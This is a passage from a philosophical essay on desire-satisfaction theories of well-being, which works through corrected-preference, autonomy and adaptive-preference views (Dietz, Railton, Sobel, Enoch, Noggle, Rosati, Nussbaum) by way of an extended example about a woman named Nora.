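Suppose someone hypnotizes a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may have done her no good, but now that she wants the book, owning it will benefit her. Dietz calls this principle Post-Acquisition Benefit. The day before the hypnosis, a bystander knows that it will happen and can't prevent it, but he can order the book to arrive once she wants it. He seems to benefit her by ordering it, even though she doesn't want it yet. Dietz calls this Bystander Benefit.

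Together, these principles mean that a theory must count satisfying the implanted desire as good for her. But if it is good for her, and the hypnotist gives her both the desire and the book, then he seems to have benefited her, which the reactive view denies.

Antifrustrationism avoids this problem, since the hypnosis creates an unsatisfied desire, which counts against the person, and the book only removes it. But it also implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for the person than never having been born, and that a life with even one frustrated desire is worse. Fehige accepts these implications. Dietz adds that antifrustrationism isn't really in the spirit of Barry's slogan, because it makes well-being depend on avoiding frustration, whether or not the person cares about avoiding frustration as such. The table supports this, since counting only frustrations leads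 Nora to give up chess.

A theory could also exclude desires that arose in the wrong way, such as through hypnosis or advertising, but then the book would do the woman no good even after she had come to want it. Desires that arose in the right way would still add to the total, so a person would still do better to acquire as many of them as she could satisfy. Dietz doubts that counting only informed desires would help, because someone who has come to want a thing may still want it however much she learns.

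On a view called actualism, we judge every life a person might have led by the desires she actually has. If the hypnotist gives the woman both the desire and the book, actualism implies that the book benefits her but that the hypnosis adds nothing. This is because, if he had bought her the book without hypnotizing her, we would still judge that life by her actual desires, which include wanting the book. But it is implausible that she would have benefited from a book she didn't want. Worse, as Eden Lin has pointed out, a person could count as well off in a life where every desire she had was frustrated, as long as that life satisfied the desires she has in her actual life.

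If we exclude future desires, as the last column of the table does, whether the book is good for the woman depends on when we ask. The bystander has to order it before she wants it, so ordering it would do her no good. Nor would a young man benefit from saving money that he will certainly want when he is old, if he doesn't care about that now.

Dietz's own proposal respects both principles by making well-being relative to whoever is judging it. He notices that the hypnotist, unlike the bystander, can decide whether the desire will exist. On his view, satisfying a desire counts as a benefit from a person's perspective at a given time only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what that person does then. So before he acts, the hypnotist can't count satisfying the implanted desire as a benefit. The bystander can, and so can the hypnotist the next day, when it is too late to change whether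 the desire exists.

But the proposal has very strange results in Nora's case. Suppose her friend is deciding whether to talk her into liking cheesecake. Doing so would not benefit Nora from the friend's perspective, but it would from the perspective of Nora's sister, who is only watching. By tomorrow, the friend will also be able to look back on it as a benefit. If Nora has no control over whether the persuasion works, it counts as a benefit from her own perspective too, so she and the friend would disagree about what is good for her and both be correct. Dietz doesn't accept the proposal, and concludes that every version of the reactive view he has considered has drawbacks.

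I doubt that this refutes the reactive view, though it shows how much its defenders have left to explain. Many people think that we have no duty to create happy people, but that once people exist we ought to make them happy. Barry modeled his slogan on that idea, and philosophers have had similar trouble turning the idea into a theory without giving it up. Dietz suggests looking to their attempts for better formulations of the reactive view. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay that starts from a passage by Arneson, defends views on which preferences matter once they exist but we have no reason to create satisfied ones for their own sake. Such views are also neutral about creating happy people, and the essay's author expects them to give less weight to preventing human extinction.

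### Reasons instead of benefits

Dale Dorsey tries to keep what is attractive in the reactive view without building it into a theory of well-being. He grants that new satisfied desires make a person better off, but denies that this gives her a prudential reason (a reason of self-interest) to acquire them. On his view, a person has a prudential reason to do something only if it would promote what she wants independently of doing it.

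Dorsey adapts Arneson's pill to explain why. An athlete dreams of Olympic-quality achievements, and will have mixed success if he pursues them. He could instead take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily manage. Dorsey thinks it would be a "terrible tragedy" for the athlete to settle for shuffleboard, and that the athlete doesn't owe it to himself to take the pill, even if the pill would make his life go better overall.

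Dietz agrees that the athlete should not take the pill, but he thinks the example counts against Dorsey. If becoming content with shuffleboard would be a tragedy for the athlete, that is a reason to think the pill would make him worse off. Dorsey needs a case in which the pill makes the athlete better off and he still has no self-interested reason to take it. It is also odd to say that someone's self-interest could favor the option that is worse for him, though Dorsey accepts this oddity. His view has another problem in easier cases. If Nora has no existing desire that cheesecake would satisfy, then on his view she has no prudential reason to try it, even if one forkful would make her love it.

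Dietz suggests that those who like the reactive view could accept that new satisfied desires make people better off and still find other kinds of reasons against creating them. Nora might have a reason to be true to herself by sticking with chess, and her friend might have a reason to respect her autonomy by leaving her ambitions alone. Neither reason counts much against recommending a slice of cheesecake. But these reasons have to be weighed against the gain in well-being, and Dietz concedes that if the desire to count grass were strong enough, the friend ought to give Nora the pill.

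## The reply from corrected preferences

Many desire theorists would say that a friend who offers Nora cheesecake is helping her discover a preference, since Nora would want cheesecake if she knew how it tasted. On their view, what is good for her depends on what she would want if she were well informed and reasoned well, which philosophers call her corrected or idealized preference. If this view is right, the friend doesn't have to decide whether brand-new desires benefit people before recommending something Nora has never wanted.

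Henry Sidgwick gave the idea its classic form. He suggested that if "good" relates to desire at all, it must mean what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, finds an earlier source in John Stuart Mill, who let people fully acquainted with two options decide which was better for them.

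Philosophers usually introduce correction as a way to get rid of bad desires. Heathwood imagines that he badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he probably wouldn't want the pie. Nora's friend needs correction to supply a desire that Nora lacks, which is harder.

### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires one at a time. A person calls the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, while nobody praises, scolds or bribes her. Brandt counts the desires that fade as irrational. Others survive, and awareness of the facts may also produce new ones. He called this process "cognitive psychotherapy", and it uses logic and established facts but no claims about what is good.

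Perhaps Nora's parents quarreled through every dinner of her childhood, and she came to expect all conversation to be like that. Brandt thought people often acquire irrational likes and dislikes by generalizing from untypical cases. If Nora kept picturing evenings of pleasant conversation, she might begin to want one. But if she pictured them for months and still preferred the garden, her indifference would pass Brandt's test, and he could not call it a mistake. His test is harder to apply to cheesecake, because she can't learn how it tastes from established facts about cream cheese and would probably have to eat some.

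Peter Railton's version involves two selves, the actual person and a better-informed one. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) starts from an instrumental view of reason, on which a person has reason to do whatever would advance her ends. Because this view doesn't let him correct people by calling their ends bad, Railton imagines them with better information and reasoning and considers what they would then want. In one of his examples, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

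For Nora, the procedure has three steps:

1. Begin with Nora as she is, including her tastes and her habits.
2. Imagine a counterpart who knows everything about Nora's psychology and circumstances, grasps it vividly, and makes no errors of reasoning.
3. Ask what this counterpart would want herself to want if she were about to take Nora's place.

The third step distinguishes Railton's view from simpler ones. With his remark about caviar, Griffin was objecting to theories that give people whatever their informed selves would like. An informed Griffin might love caviar and still not want anyone to serve it to the untrained Griffin. Similarly, an informed Nora might love conversation but know that the actual Nora would be bored by it all winter. The informed Nora might think the boredom worth it and want the actual Nora to start wanting conversation anyway, or she might tell her to stay in the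 garden. Railton's procedure is the closest of the three to the friend's advice because it concerns what a person should want, and not only what she should get.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) says that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing a thing means wanting to want it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Nora would imagine in detail what it would be like to spend her evenings talking, then ask herself whether she wanted to want that. She might find that she did, even if she would still rather be alone tonight.

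Lewis's definition is about value in general, which may differ from Nora's own well-being. He also has to say who "we" are. If "we" includes Nora's sister and most other people, conversation could be a value even if Nora would never warm to it, but then it is less clear why that should matter to her.

### Pineapple

In the clearest case for correction, Sobel supposes that he would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it, but that he has no desire for it now. His present lack of desire hardly shows that pineapple would not be good for him. Nora may be in the same position with cheesecake. If so, all three procedures can recommend it, provided that Brandt's allows her to taste it.

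Someone who simply adds up satisfied desires can recommend pineapple too, because Sobel would want more of it as soon as he tasted it. Heathwood thinks this answer also works for the pie. Eating it is good in itself for him because he wants it so much, but bad for him overall because being ill would frustrate many of his later desires. He sees two advantages in leaving desires uncorrected. He doesn't have to assume that a better-informed Heathwood would lose his craving, and he doesn't have to explain what counts as being well informed.

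Correction has an advantage in a case like Kate's. Before she takes the pill that makes her want a red tree near the Sydney Opera House, she could learn everything about that tree and still not care what color it was. So a theorist who considers what people would want if informed can recommend the pineapple and reject the pill, which the simple sum does not allow. But the theorist has to specify whether he means Kate before or after the pill, because once she has taken it, her desire for a red tree might persist however much she learned.

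### Strangers on trains

Psychologists have found that many people are badly informed about conversation. In *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014), Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder randomly assigned Chicago-area commuters to three groups for that day's journey. One group had to start a conversation with a stranger and try to make a connection, another had to keep to themselves and enjoy the solitude, and the third traveled as usual. Afterward, they all reported how the journey had gone. Other commuters only imagined these journeys and predicted how they would feel.

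The commuters who made predictions expected to enjoy solitude more than conversation. Among those who actually made the journeys, the people who talked reported the most pleasant commutes and thought them no less productive. Epley and Schroeder found the same pattern on buses. They attributed part of the mistake to people underestimating how willing strangers are to talk, which keeps them from trying it and finding out. In a laboratory waiting room, people whom a stranger engaged in conversation enjoyed it as much as those told to start one.

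Schroeder, Donald Lyons and Epley repeated the train experiment in the London area (*Hello, Stranger?*, 2022). As before, the passengers who talked had better journeys. Much of people's reluctance seemed to come from worry about starting a conversation.

These are self-reports from people who had agreed to follow instructions, and some may have been inclined to say it went well. The results are also averages, so some commuters who expected to hate talking may have been right about themselves. But the experiments are good evidence that many people avoid something they would like.

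That supports correction if the commuters already wanted a pleasant journey, as nearly everyone does. They are like the man in Bernard Williams's example who wants gin and is about to drink petrol from a bottle he thinks contains gin. He needs better information about how to achieve his aim, not a new aim. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, would treat many apparent corrections this way. Hubin takes a person's disappointment on getting something as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. On this reading, the commuters wanted enjoyment all along and were wrong about where to find it.

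The experiments do not show that conversation is good apart from enjoyment, because the travelers were reporting how much they had enjoyed themselves. If they had been happier sitting in silence, the same reasoning would have favored silence. Nora's friend thinks a long talk with her sister would be worth having even if Nora found it rather tiring, and ratings of how pleasant a journey was cannot confirm or count against that view.

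It's also unclear how far the results apply to Nora, who already has plenty of experience with conversation. She may still be making the commuters' mistake, because she has had many short conversations but perhaps hardly any of the long ones her friend has in mind.

### What the informed Nora would have to know

To advise Nora about conversation, her informed self has to compare a life full of talk with a quiet one, and know vividly what each is like for the person living it. Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all published doubts that anyone could do this for all the lives open to a person. In Sobel's example, to know what each of your possible first kisses would be like, you would have to experience many of them, but after one or two you could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anybody.

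Nora's quiet life raises the same problem. Part of what makes her evenings good is that she doesn't miss anyone. A counterpart who remembered forty years of close friendship could know this fact about Nora, but the quiet of the garden would feel different to her. If her memory were erased and she lived each life in turn, she would still need some way to compare them at the end. With only written reports to go on, she would lack the vivid acquaintance that the theory requires. If all her memories came back, she would again be unable to experience the quiet as Nora does.

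How serious this objection is depends on the size of the choice. A person who has tasted pineapple can remember well enough what it was like not to have tasted it, and can say whether she is glad she did. The commuters could do much the same. The objection is far more serious when the choice would change what kind of person someone is, and those are the choices people most want advice about.

The informed self might also be a poor adviser, however much it knows, because it dislikes the person it advises. Heathwood points out that Griffin's informed self might feel only disdain for a man who can't appreciate caviar, and wish him ill. An informed Nora who loved good talk might feel the same way about the actual Nora among her beans. Stipulating that the adviser wants whatever is good for the person she advises would solve this problem but make the theory circular, because the theory is meant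 to explain what is good for that person.

It is also unclear why Nora should listen to her counterpart. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account will have trouble achieving all of its aims. The account identifies a person's good with natural facts that don't depend on her opinions, but it also aims to have authority for her. If Nora learned that her counterpart wanted her to want conversation, she could accept this as true, be completely unmoved, and ask what it had to do with her. Someone could answer that she would care if she had her counterpart's information. That answer is better in Lonnie's case, where the information about milk and dehydration bears on something he already wants, than in Nora's, where the change would be in what she wants for its own sake.

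### Different procedures, different answers

There could be several informed versions of Nora, and they could disagree. One version first hears her sister explain why she left her husband, and then sits through a hundred evenings with bores. She might decide that the good evenings are worth the dull ones. Another version meets the bores first and has stopped listening by the time her sister begins to talk. Both end up with the same information, but because they got it in a different order, one wants conversation and the other doesn't.

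The procedures also differ in what they add to the facts. Some philosophers want the corrected self to be calm, while others want it to have a vivid imagination, sympathy or consistent desires. A calm Nora may be happy with her garden, but a sympathetic Nora may feel unable to leave her sister to eat alone. We can't learn from facts about conversation which of these qualities the corrected Nora should have.

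Nora's own choice may not determine which procedure is right for her, because she may have no settled view about procedures, or she may prefer one that never exposes her to any talk. If we ask instead which procedure she would choose after correction, we need to have corrected her already. Requiring that she approve of the procedure once she has been through it doesn't help much, because indoctrination can pass that test as easily as education. The woman who was hypnotized into wanting *The Song of Roland*, for example, may be very grateful to the hypnotist.

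One reasonable response is to look for what all the plausible procedures agree on. None would have Nora drink the weedkiller, and most would have her try the cheesecake. Where they disagree, the theory could say that there is no fact about what is good for her, much as there may be no fact about exactly how many hairs a bald man can have. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful machine should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. His proposal relies on a good deal of this kind of agreement.

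Nora could still treat her informed selves as advisers. But if they disagreed about conversation, she would have to choose which of them to trust, and nothing in the theory would make one choice better than another. Her friend, who thinks conversation is good, would think there was a better choice.

### Easy desires again

Correcting desires does not solve the problem of the pill that would replace Nora's chess ambition with a desire to count blades of grass. Arneson argues that a theory that corrects desires still favors whatever gives a person the most informed satisfaction. Nora's new desire might well survive her learning everything there is to know about grass. If it did, she could still expect more satisfaction from counting grass than from chess, and the theory would still favor the pill.

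Some theorists hope that nobody with full information would want to count blades of grass or torture kittens. Heathwood finds it hard to see why information would always remove such desires. He suspects that people who expect this have tacitly assumed that correction removes desires for things it isn't good to get.

Railton can do somewhat better here, because he asks what an informed Nora would want for herself before she takes the pill. She might be horrified by the prospect of counting grass, and then the pill would not be good for her. But Railton's theory doesn't guarantee this reaction. She might consider how unlikely she is to succeed at chess and want to take the pill. If she would be horrified, a critic will say it is because she sees that chess is more worth doing than counting grass.

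### Why correct desires at all?

David Enoch turned that suspicion into a general argument in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He compares correcting preferences to checking a watch's battery. The check makes sense if you want to know the time, because there is a correct time and a watch with a weak battery may not show it. But suppose the correct time were whatever your watch showed, simply because your watch showed it. Then no reading could be wrong, and you would have no reason to check the battery.

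His challenge to theories that correct desires runs as follows:

1. On these theories, a person's informed desires make things good for her. They are not just evidence of what is good.
2. Someone who holds such a theory must explain why informed desires have this power and the person's actual desires do not.
3. If informed desires have it because they are more likely to pick out what is good for her, then some things are good for her already. That value does the work, and her desires only track it.
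4. If they don't have it for that reason, the choice of informed desires over actual ones, or of one procedure over another, looks arbitrary.
5. The theorist can't simply go back to actual desires, because they give the wrong answers in too many cases.

Enoch thinks a theory based on informed desires needs more in its favor than a match with our judgments about what is good for people, because many different theories could be made to match those judgments. He also notes that people who are unsure what is good for them often try to learn more before they decide. He attributes this to their belief, true or false, that there are independent facts about value and that information helps to find them.

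Enoch concedes that his argument does not count against a theorist who admits that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers corrected desires as a replacement. As Sobel observes, several of the best-known defenders of correction, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, presented their theories in this spirit. So the argument applies to fewer actual theorists than it first appears to, and fully only to those who claim that corrected desires are what people have meant by a person's good all along.

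### How far Sobel's answer succeeds

Sobel thinks a desire theorist can meet the challenge without any such admission. He says informed desires do get something right, namely what an option would be like, but that this isn't a fact about value. In a careful test of which flavor of ice cream a person likes best, for example, the tester has her cleanse her palate between flavors, varies the order, and makes sure she is about equally hungry each time. Nobody has to know beforehand which flavor ought to win, and the test could be double-blind. The precautions make sense because they show her what each flavor is really like.

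Sobel argues that desire theorists have a particular reason to care about accuracy, which comes from the nature of wanting. If a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart because she pictures a happy marriage that the two of them could never have, then in a sense she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Informed desires are more truly desires for their objects. So if a person's good consists in getting what she wants, it is natural to count the desires she would have if she saw their objects accurately.

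This seems right about pineapple, and it answers step 4 of the argument, at least for corrections that give people accurate information. Sobel also has a good reply to the charge that theorists chose full information to get the results they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, so full information would be a strange choice for anyone trying to rig the outcome.

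He also rejects Enoch's argument that desire theorists should favor actual desires to begin with because they want a person's good to appeal to her as she actually is. People new to a town ask the locals where to eat, and the food they would come to like doesn't feel alien to them. People are often more alienated from their actual desires, such as a craving they wish they didn't have, than from the desires that more information would give them. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remains.

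Even if Sobel is right, his rationale justifies fewer corrections than many theorists want. It supports giving Nora an accurate picture of conversation, but it does not obviously support making her calm, sympathetic, or consistent unless she needs those qualities to see conversation accurately. A theorist who wants to include them for other reasons still has to answer Enoch's objection.

His answer is also harder to apply to conversation than to ice cream, because it is less clear what an accurate picture would include. Take the evening when Nora finally understands why her sister left her husband. If an accurate picture includes only how the evening would feel and a neutral description of what would happen, Nora could have the whole picture and still prefer the garden. Sobel would then have to say that the evening isn't good for her, at least in itself. If the picture also includes the fact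 that this understanding is worth having, correcting her preferences would involve telling her what is valuable, which a desire theorist can't allow. Scanlon's argument about learning French raises the same difficulty.

Learning about conversation can also change the learner. Sobel can learn what pineapple is like from one bite and remain otherwise much as he was. Nora might need a year of long evenings with her sister before she knew what such evenings were like, and by then she would have new habits and care about different people. If she then wanted conversation, it might be partly because she saw it more accurately and partly because she had grown used to it. Under Sobel's rationale, only the first reason has authority, and Nora or anyone else would find it very difficult to separate the two.

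## The reply from autonomous preferences

If Nora does come to love conversation after a year of long evenings with her sister, some philosophers would care less about what she had learned than about whether the new desire was her own. They hold that satisfying a preference benefits a person only if the preference is autonomous, or at least benefits her more if it is. Roughly, a preference is autonomous if she formed or endorsed it through her own reflection and it didn't result from manipulation or mere constraint.

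Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a preference is autonomous, and they give different results. To compare them, suppose that Nora now dislikes conversation, and that this could have come about in three ways. Reflective Nora has had close friends and long talks, thought about them in her thirties, and decided that she prefers quiet. Isolated Nora grew up on a remote farm with parents who hardly spoke, and learned early not to look for company. Trained Nora enjoyed talking until she bought a device whose maker earns money for every hour she spends with it. Over two years it rewarded her for staying in, and she came to find other people slow and tiring. All three turn down the same dinner invitation, and simply adding up satisfied desires gives the same result for all three.

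### Four tests

The social theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which a person's preferences shrink to match her narrow options without her noticing. He contrasted it with character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes her own desires, as the Stoics advised. Both can lead to the same preferences, but Elster thought that adaptive preference formation usually lowers a person's opinion of what she can't have, while character planning usually raises her opinion of what she can have. The fox would also probably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

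Reflective Nora is close to being a character planner. Isolated Nora acquired her dislike of company without noticing, as the fox acquired his of the grapes. But unlike the fox, she never wanted what she now dislikes, and she still doesn't want it years after moving to a town full of friendly neighbors. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) allows for people like her because it covers preferences that form under narrow options as well as those that change under them. Trained Nora fits the contrast least well, since she has as many invitations as ever and her preferences changed because of somebody else's plan.

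Harry Frankfurt's test, from a 1971 paper, is whether a person wants to have the desire that moves her. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wishes the craving did not move him, so it acts on him almost like an outside force. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. Reflective Nora is glad to be someone who likes quiet. Isolated Nora may wish she could enjoy a dinner party, in which case her dislike of dinner parties is not fully her own, or she may never have thought about it.

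Trained Nora is a harder case, because a competent device maker would also train her to be pleased with her dislike, and she would then pass. Frankfurt accepted results like this, since he thought it didn't matter how a person had come to identify with her desires. John Christman disagreed. Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default* that Christman started from the theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin and added a condition about how the person acquired the desire. Roughly, she must not feel alienated from it when she thinks about that history. Trained Nora might well be furious if she learned why the maker had trained her. But if the training had left her unable to mind, she would pass again, so Christman also has to require that nothing has distorted her reflection.

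Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, offers an explanation of why endorsement matters. He pictures a person's beliefs and desires as a web. At the center are her convictions and projects, along with some needs that he thinks we all share, such as love and self-esteem. Passing whims are at the edge. Only changes at the center can make her a different person, psychologically speaking. Noggle imagines himself turning into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi, and finds that he could not identify with what the neo-Nazi wanted. On his view, wanting to have a desire is a sign that the desire is one's own only because such higher-order wants usually come from the center. When a higher-order want conflicts with the center, he sides with the center.

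This also limits how far anyone may correct a person's preferences. We can consider what Nora would want if she knew more, as long as she would keep the concerns that make her who she is. In one of Noggle's examples, an unhappy loner named Dave has never thought of getting a cat, although one would relieve his loneliness. Wanting a cat would not change Dave's central concerns, so we can count the cat as good for him. For Noggle, such corrections bring a person's lesser desires into line with her deeper ones, which gives him an answer to Enoch's question about why anyone should correct desires at all. He denies that the corrections help us detect what is valuable in the way that better evidence helps us detect what is true.

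Reflective Nora's dislike of conversation may be so bound up with her garden and her long walks that it belongs to the center. Noggle thinks conditioned desires stay cut off from a person's ordinary beliefs, which puts them at the outermost edge. That would let us discount trained Nora's dislike, at least at first. But after twenty years, when her friends have gone and she has arranged her days around the device, much of the rest of the web may depend on that dislike. And what people learn earliest often goes deepest, so isolated Nora's childhood may have put her dislike at the center, where Noggle's test protects it. He could say that her need for love is at the center too, and that she is in conflict with herself, but she isn't unhappy as Dave was.

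Connie Rosati's distinction between what suits a person and what she has "been made to fit" works best for trained Nora, because the device maker turned her into someone whom solitude suits. Isolated Nora is harder to classify because she had no earlier self whom company suited. Talkative households tend to raise talkative children, so if an upbringing counts as being made to fit, hardly anything suits anyone in Rosati's sense.

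Rosati therefore needs to say which ways of shaping a person leave her with a good that is still her own, and her work suggests that much depends on whether she does the shaping herself. *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006) starts from the fact that people are short of money and time, grow too old for some pursuits, and can't satisfy all their preferences. Rosati presents dealing with these limits as a practical task that we face as creatures capable of autonomy. On this view, a woman can deliberately change until conversation suits her, and conversation can still be her own good because she made the change herself.

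### The autonomous bare person

We can build any of these tests into the formula for lifetime well-being by giving each desire a weight, *a*, between 0 for a desire that isn't the person's own at all and 1 for one that fully is:

W = a₁s₁x₁ + a₂s₂x₂ + … + aₙsₙxₙ

If we set *a* at 0 for desires that come from pills, Kate gains nothing from her red tree. Parfit's addict also gains nothing from his morning injections if he would rather not crave them. This improves on the simple sum. But the expected contribution of a new desire is now *as*(2*p* − 1), so the ranking among desires with an *a* of 1 is unchanged, and strong desires that are easy to satisfy still rank highest.

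Arneson presses this point with what he calls the autonomous bare person. Rawls's bare person would drop any attachment for one that promised more satisfaction, but she can still have a mind of her own. Suppose that Nora, under no pressure from anyone, thinks about her life for months and concludes that she cares most about getting what she wants. Chess is too likely to disappoint her, so she gives it up and patiently teaches herself to love counting blades of grass.

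She seems to pass all four tests. She planned the change herself and is glad to have the desire. She still holds her most central commitment, which is to satisfaction, and nobody made her fit her new life. The theory must then count her satisfactions in full. If choosing grass over chess was a mistake, a lack of autonomy does not explain why.

Few people are like this, and Noggle could point out that most of us have central attachments that such a policy would destroy. That seems a good reason for Heathcliff to refuse a pill that would make him care about wool instead of Catherine. But Noggle's test protects any central attachment, whatever its object, so a woman who had already built her life around counting grass could, on the same grounds, refuse a pill that would make her care about chess instead.

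So requiring autonomy removes or discounts some of the desires a person has or might acquire, but it gives her no way to choose among the rest. Nora could autonomously come to love conversation, the cello or counting roof tiles, and her friend's advice was about which of these to love.

Rosati comes closest to supplying such advice. In *Featured Philosop-her*, she argues that a person has some reason to pursue things that are not yet good for her but could become so if she chose them and worked to fit herself to them. She calls these conditional reasons. Nora's friend could say that Nora has a conditional reason to learn to enjoy conversation, even though she has no desire to do so now.

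But Nora has the same sort of reason to take up anything else that could come to suit her, possibly including grass. Rosati narrows the options with the idea of a self-ideal, a person's conception of who she is and what her life is about. As a young woman, Rosati vowed to give blood if she ever weighed the required 110 pounds. She didn't stably reach that weight until her mid-forties, and she went to give blood in January 2010, some 35 years after the vow. She thinks the vow gave her a reason to go, because keeping it helped to make her the person she took herself to be.

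If Nora had promised herself at fifteen that she would be someone her sister could confide in, she would have a similar reason to take up conversation now. This is a better reason than that talkers get promoted, because learning to listen would be part of being that sort of sister, not just a means to something else. But the reason still depends on the promise. If she had dreamed at fifteen of being a hermit, she would have the same kind of reason to stay in the garden.

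### Desires that somebody else planted

Discounting desires that aren't a person's own also brings back Dietz's difficulty about *The Song of Roland*, because it implies that a book the hypnotized woman now longs for would do nothing for her. Discounting dislikes raises the same problem. Suppose that trained Nora's friend learns about the device and starts taking her to dinner parties, reasoning that her dislike of conversation doesn't count. Nora would be miserable at them, and no less so because a company had caused her dislike.

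One could reply that she also has an autonomous desire not to be miserable, and that leaving her at home satisfies it. This treats her dislike like a headache, which we should take into account while it lasts but would do better to cure. That may be right about trained Nora and about the book, but it seems wrong about a cellist whose father bullied her into practicing and who, at forty, loves the instrument. Playing does far more for her than relieve discomfort. Frankfurt can count her love of the cello in full because she is glad to have it, but he would have to count the hypnotized woman's desire in full too, once she was glad to have it. A condition on how desires are acquired would exclude the one the hypnotist produced, but it might also exclude the cellist's love of the cello if she still resented how she came to it.

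A preference-based theory could follow Dietz's suggestion and treat respect for autonomy as a separate reason against creating a desire, while counting every satisfaction once the desire exists. This would be tidier, but it gives up the claim that only a person's own preferences count toward her well-being. A pill that made Nora love counting grass would again leave her better off, and the objection to giving it to her secretly would be that she should have had a say.

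### Is a filter enough?

A desire theorist might answer that he only offered a filter. If he thinks that people's good is up to them, he should let them choose their new desires too, and object only when somebody else does the choosing. Noggle compares asking what would make a person's life go well to asking what move to make in a game of chess. Asking what kind of person to become is more like asking which game to play, and the rules of chess can't settle that. When we choose between life as an underpaid social worker and life as a wealthy drug dealer, we usually consider not only which would leave us better off, but also moral ideals or ideas about what sort of life is admirable.

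This is a sensible division of labor, but it means that the friend's advice is no longer about Nora's well-being. It also brings back standards that don't come from Nora's own outlook. Noggle accepts this, and also that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of question. He discusses an example of Rosati's, a man he calls Randy, who has organized his life around the teachings of Ayn Rand. Other people, including members of his family, find Randy rude and dogmatic, and he would like to be less isolated. Noggle suggests that Randy could ask which change would preserve most of what he cares about. That question is useful to Randy because he already wants friends. If his principles had led him to stop wanting them, he would have no conflict to resolve.

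Alternatively, autonomy might itself be good for people. That would explain why hypnosis seems to harm the woman even if she gets her book. It would also support definite advice for Nora, that she should find out where her dislike of conversation came from. This may be the best advice anyone could offer isolated Nora and trained Nora.

But autonomy would then be good for Nora whether or not she wanted it, and not everyone wants it. A soldier may be happiest when his sergeant decides everything, and may have no wish to reflect on this. Anyone who says he is missing something concedes one objective value, and a critic will ask why understanding other people shouldn't be a second. A defender could reply that autonomy is only the condition under which other things count as a person's own good, and not an objective good itself. Autonomy then adds no value by itself and again only filters preferences.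 On either account, the woman who autonomously counts grass is just as autonomous as the chess player.

### Adaptive preferences

The dispute matters in practice when officials judge how well off people are by how satisfied they are. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government program encouraged them to think about their situation, they apparently saw nothing wrong with it. An official who relied on their complaints would therefore have had no reason to improve their water supply.

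Nussbaum judges such preferences by a list of things she thinks everyone should be able to do and be, such as being healthy and living with and for others. Serene Khader also relies on a standard of flourishing in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), but a more modest one. She worries about preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, were formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. She doesn't think people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. For example, a woman who eats last and least may be making an intelligent bargain in a household where she has few alternatives.

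Unlike the tests of autonomy, both of them provide a way to identify which desires people would do better to have. But they rely on a standard other than preferences, so a desire theorist can't use their answer.

Bruckner argues that many of the preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worthy of pursuit, and that the person's own appraisal separates these from the ones that aren't. The case of a pianist who damages her hand and comes to love composing supports him. She has adapted to narrower options, but it would be insulting to tell her that her new love doesn't count. Everyone adapts to some limits, such as being unable to fly, so adaptation alone can't make a preference defective.

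An appeal to flourishing can seem paternalistic, as if a professor were telling poor women that they don't know what is good for them. But Nussbaum asks governments to give adults real opportunities that they are free to use or ignore, and Khader wants development workers to deliberate with the people they are trying to help. Nussbaum and Khader can also reply that taking preferences at face value isn't neutral, because it favors governments that would rather not pay for services such as water pipes.

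*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* criticizes Elster, Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen for overlooking the case for adapting one's preferences and for failing to distinguish different kinds of psychological change. The paper accepts that an adapted preference can be autonomous and carry authority for the person who holds it, but recommends caution about the role such preferences play in politics. This distinction between personal authority and political role seems right. A woman may have been wise to accept walking two miles for water, but her acceptance is a poor reason not to lay a pipe. The distinction doesn't fully answer the charge, though, because the program in Andhra Pradesh also set out to change what people thought, and somebody had to decide that they should think differently.

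The gentler case of Isolated Nora divides these philosophers. Nussbaum would presumably want her to have a real chance of company, including any help she needed to feel at ease with people, and would then respect her refusal. Khader might see no problem, since Nora is healthy and busy, and years among friendly neighbors haven't changed her mind. Bruckner would ask what Nora thinks of her dislike of company. Suppose she says she knows her childhood was odd, has thought about it a good deal, and likes her life.

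A critic could doubt whether Nora, who has hardly ever had a long conversation, can appraise a life without them. If Bruckner replied that she must try a few first, he would need a standard for how much experience and reflection is enough, and her own approval could not supply it. If he accepted her appraisal as it stands, her friend might still think that she was missing something, but could no longer blame the farm or the way Nora had made up her mind. The friend would have to say that conversation is good and that Nora has failed to see it.

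## The view that desires should answer to what is good

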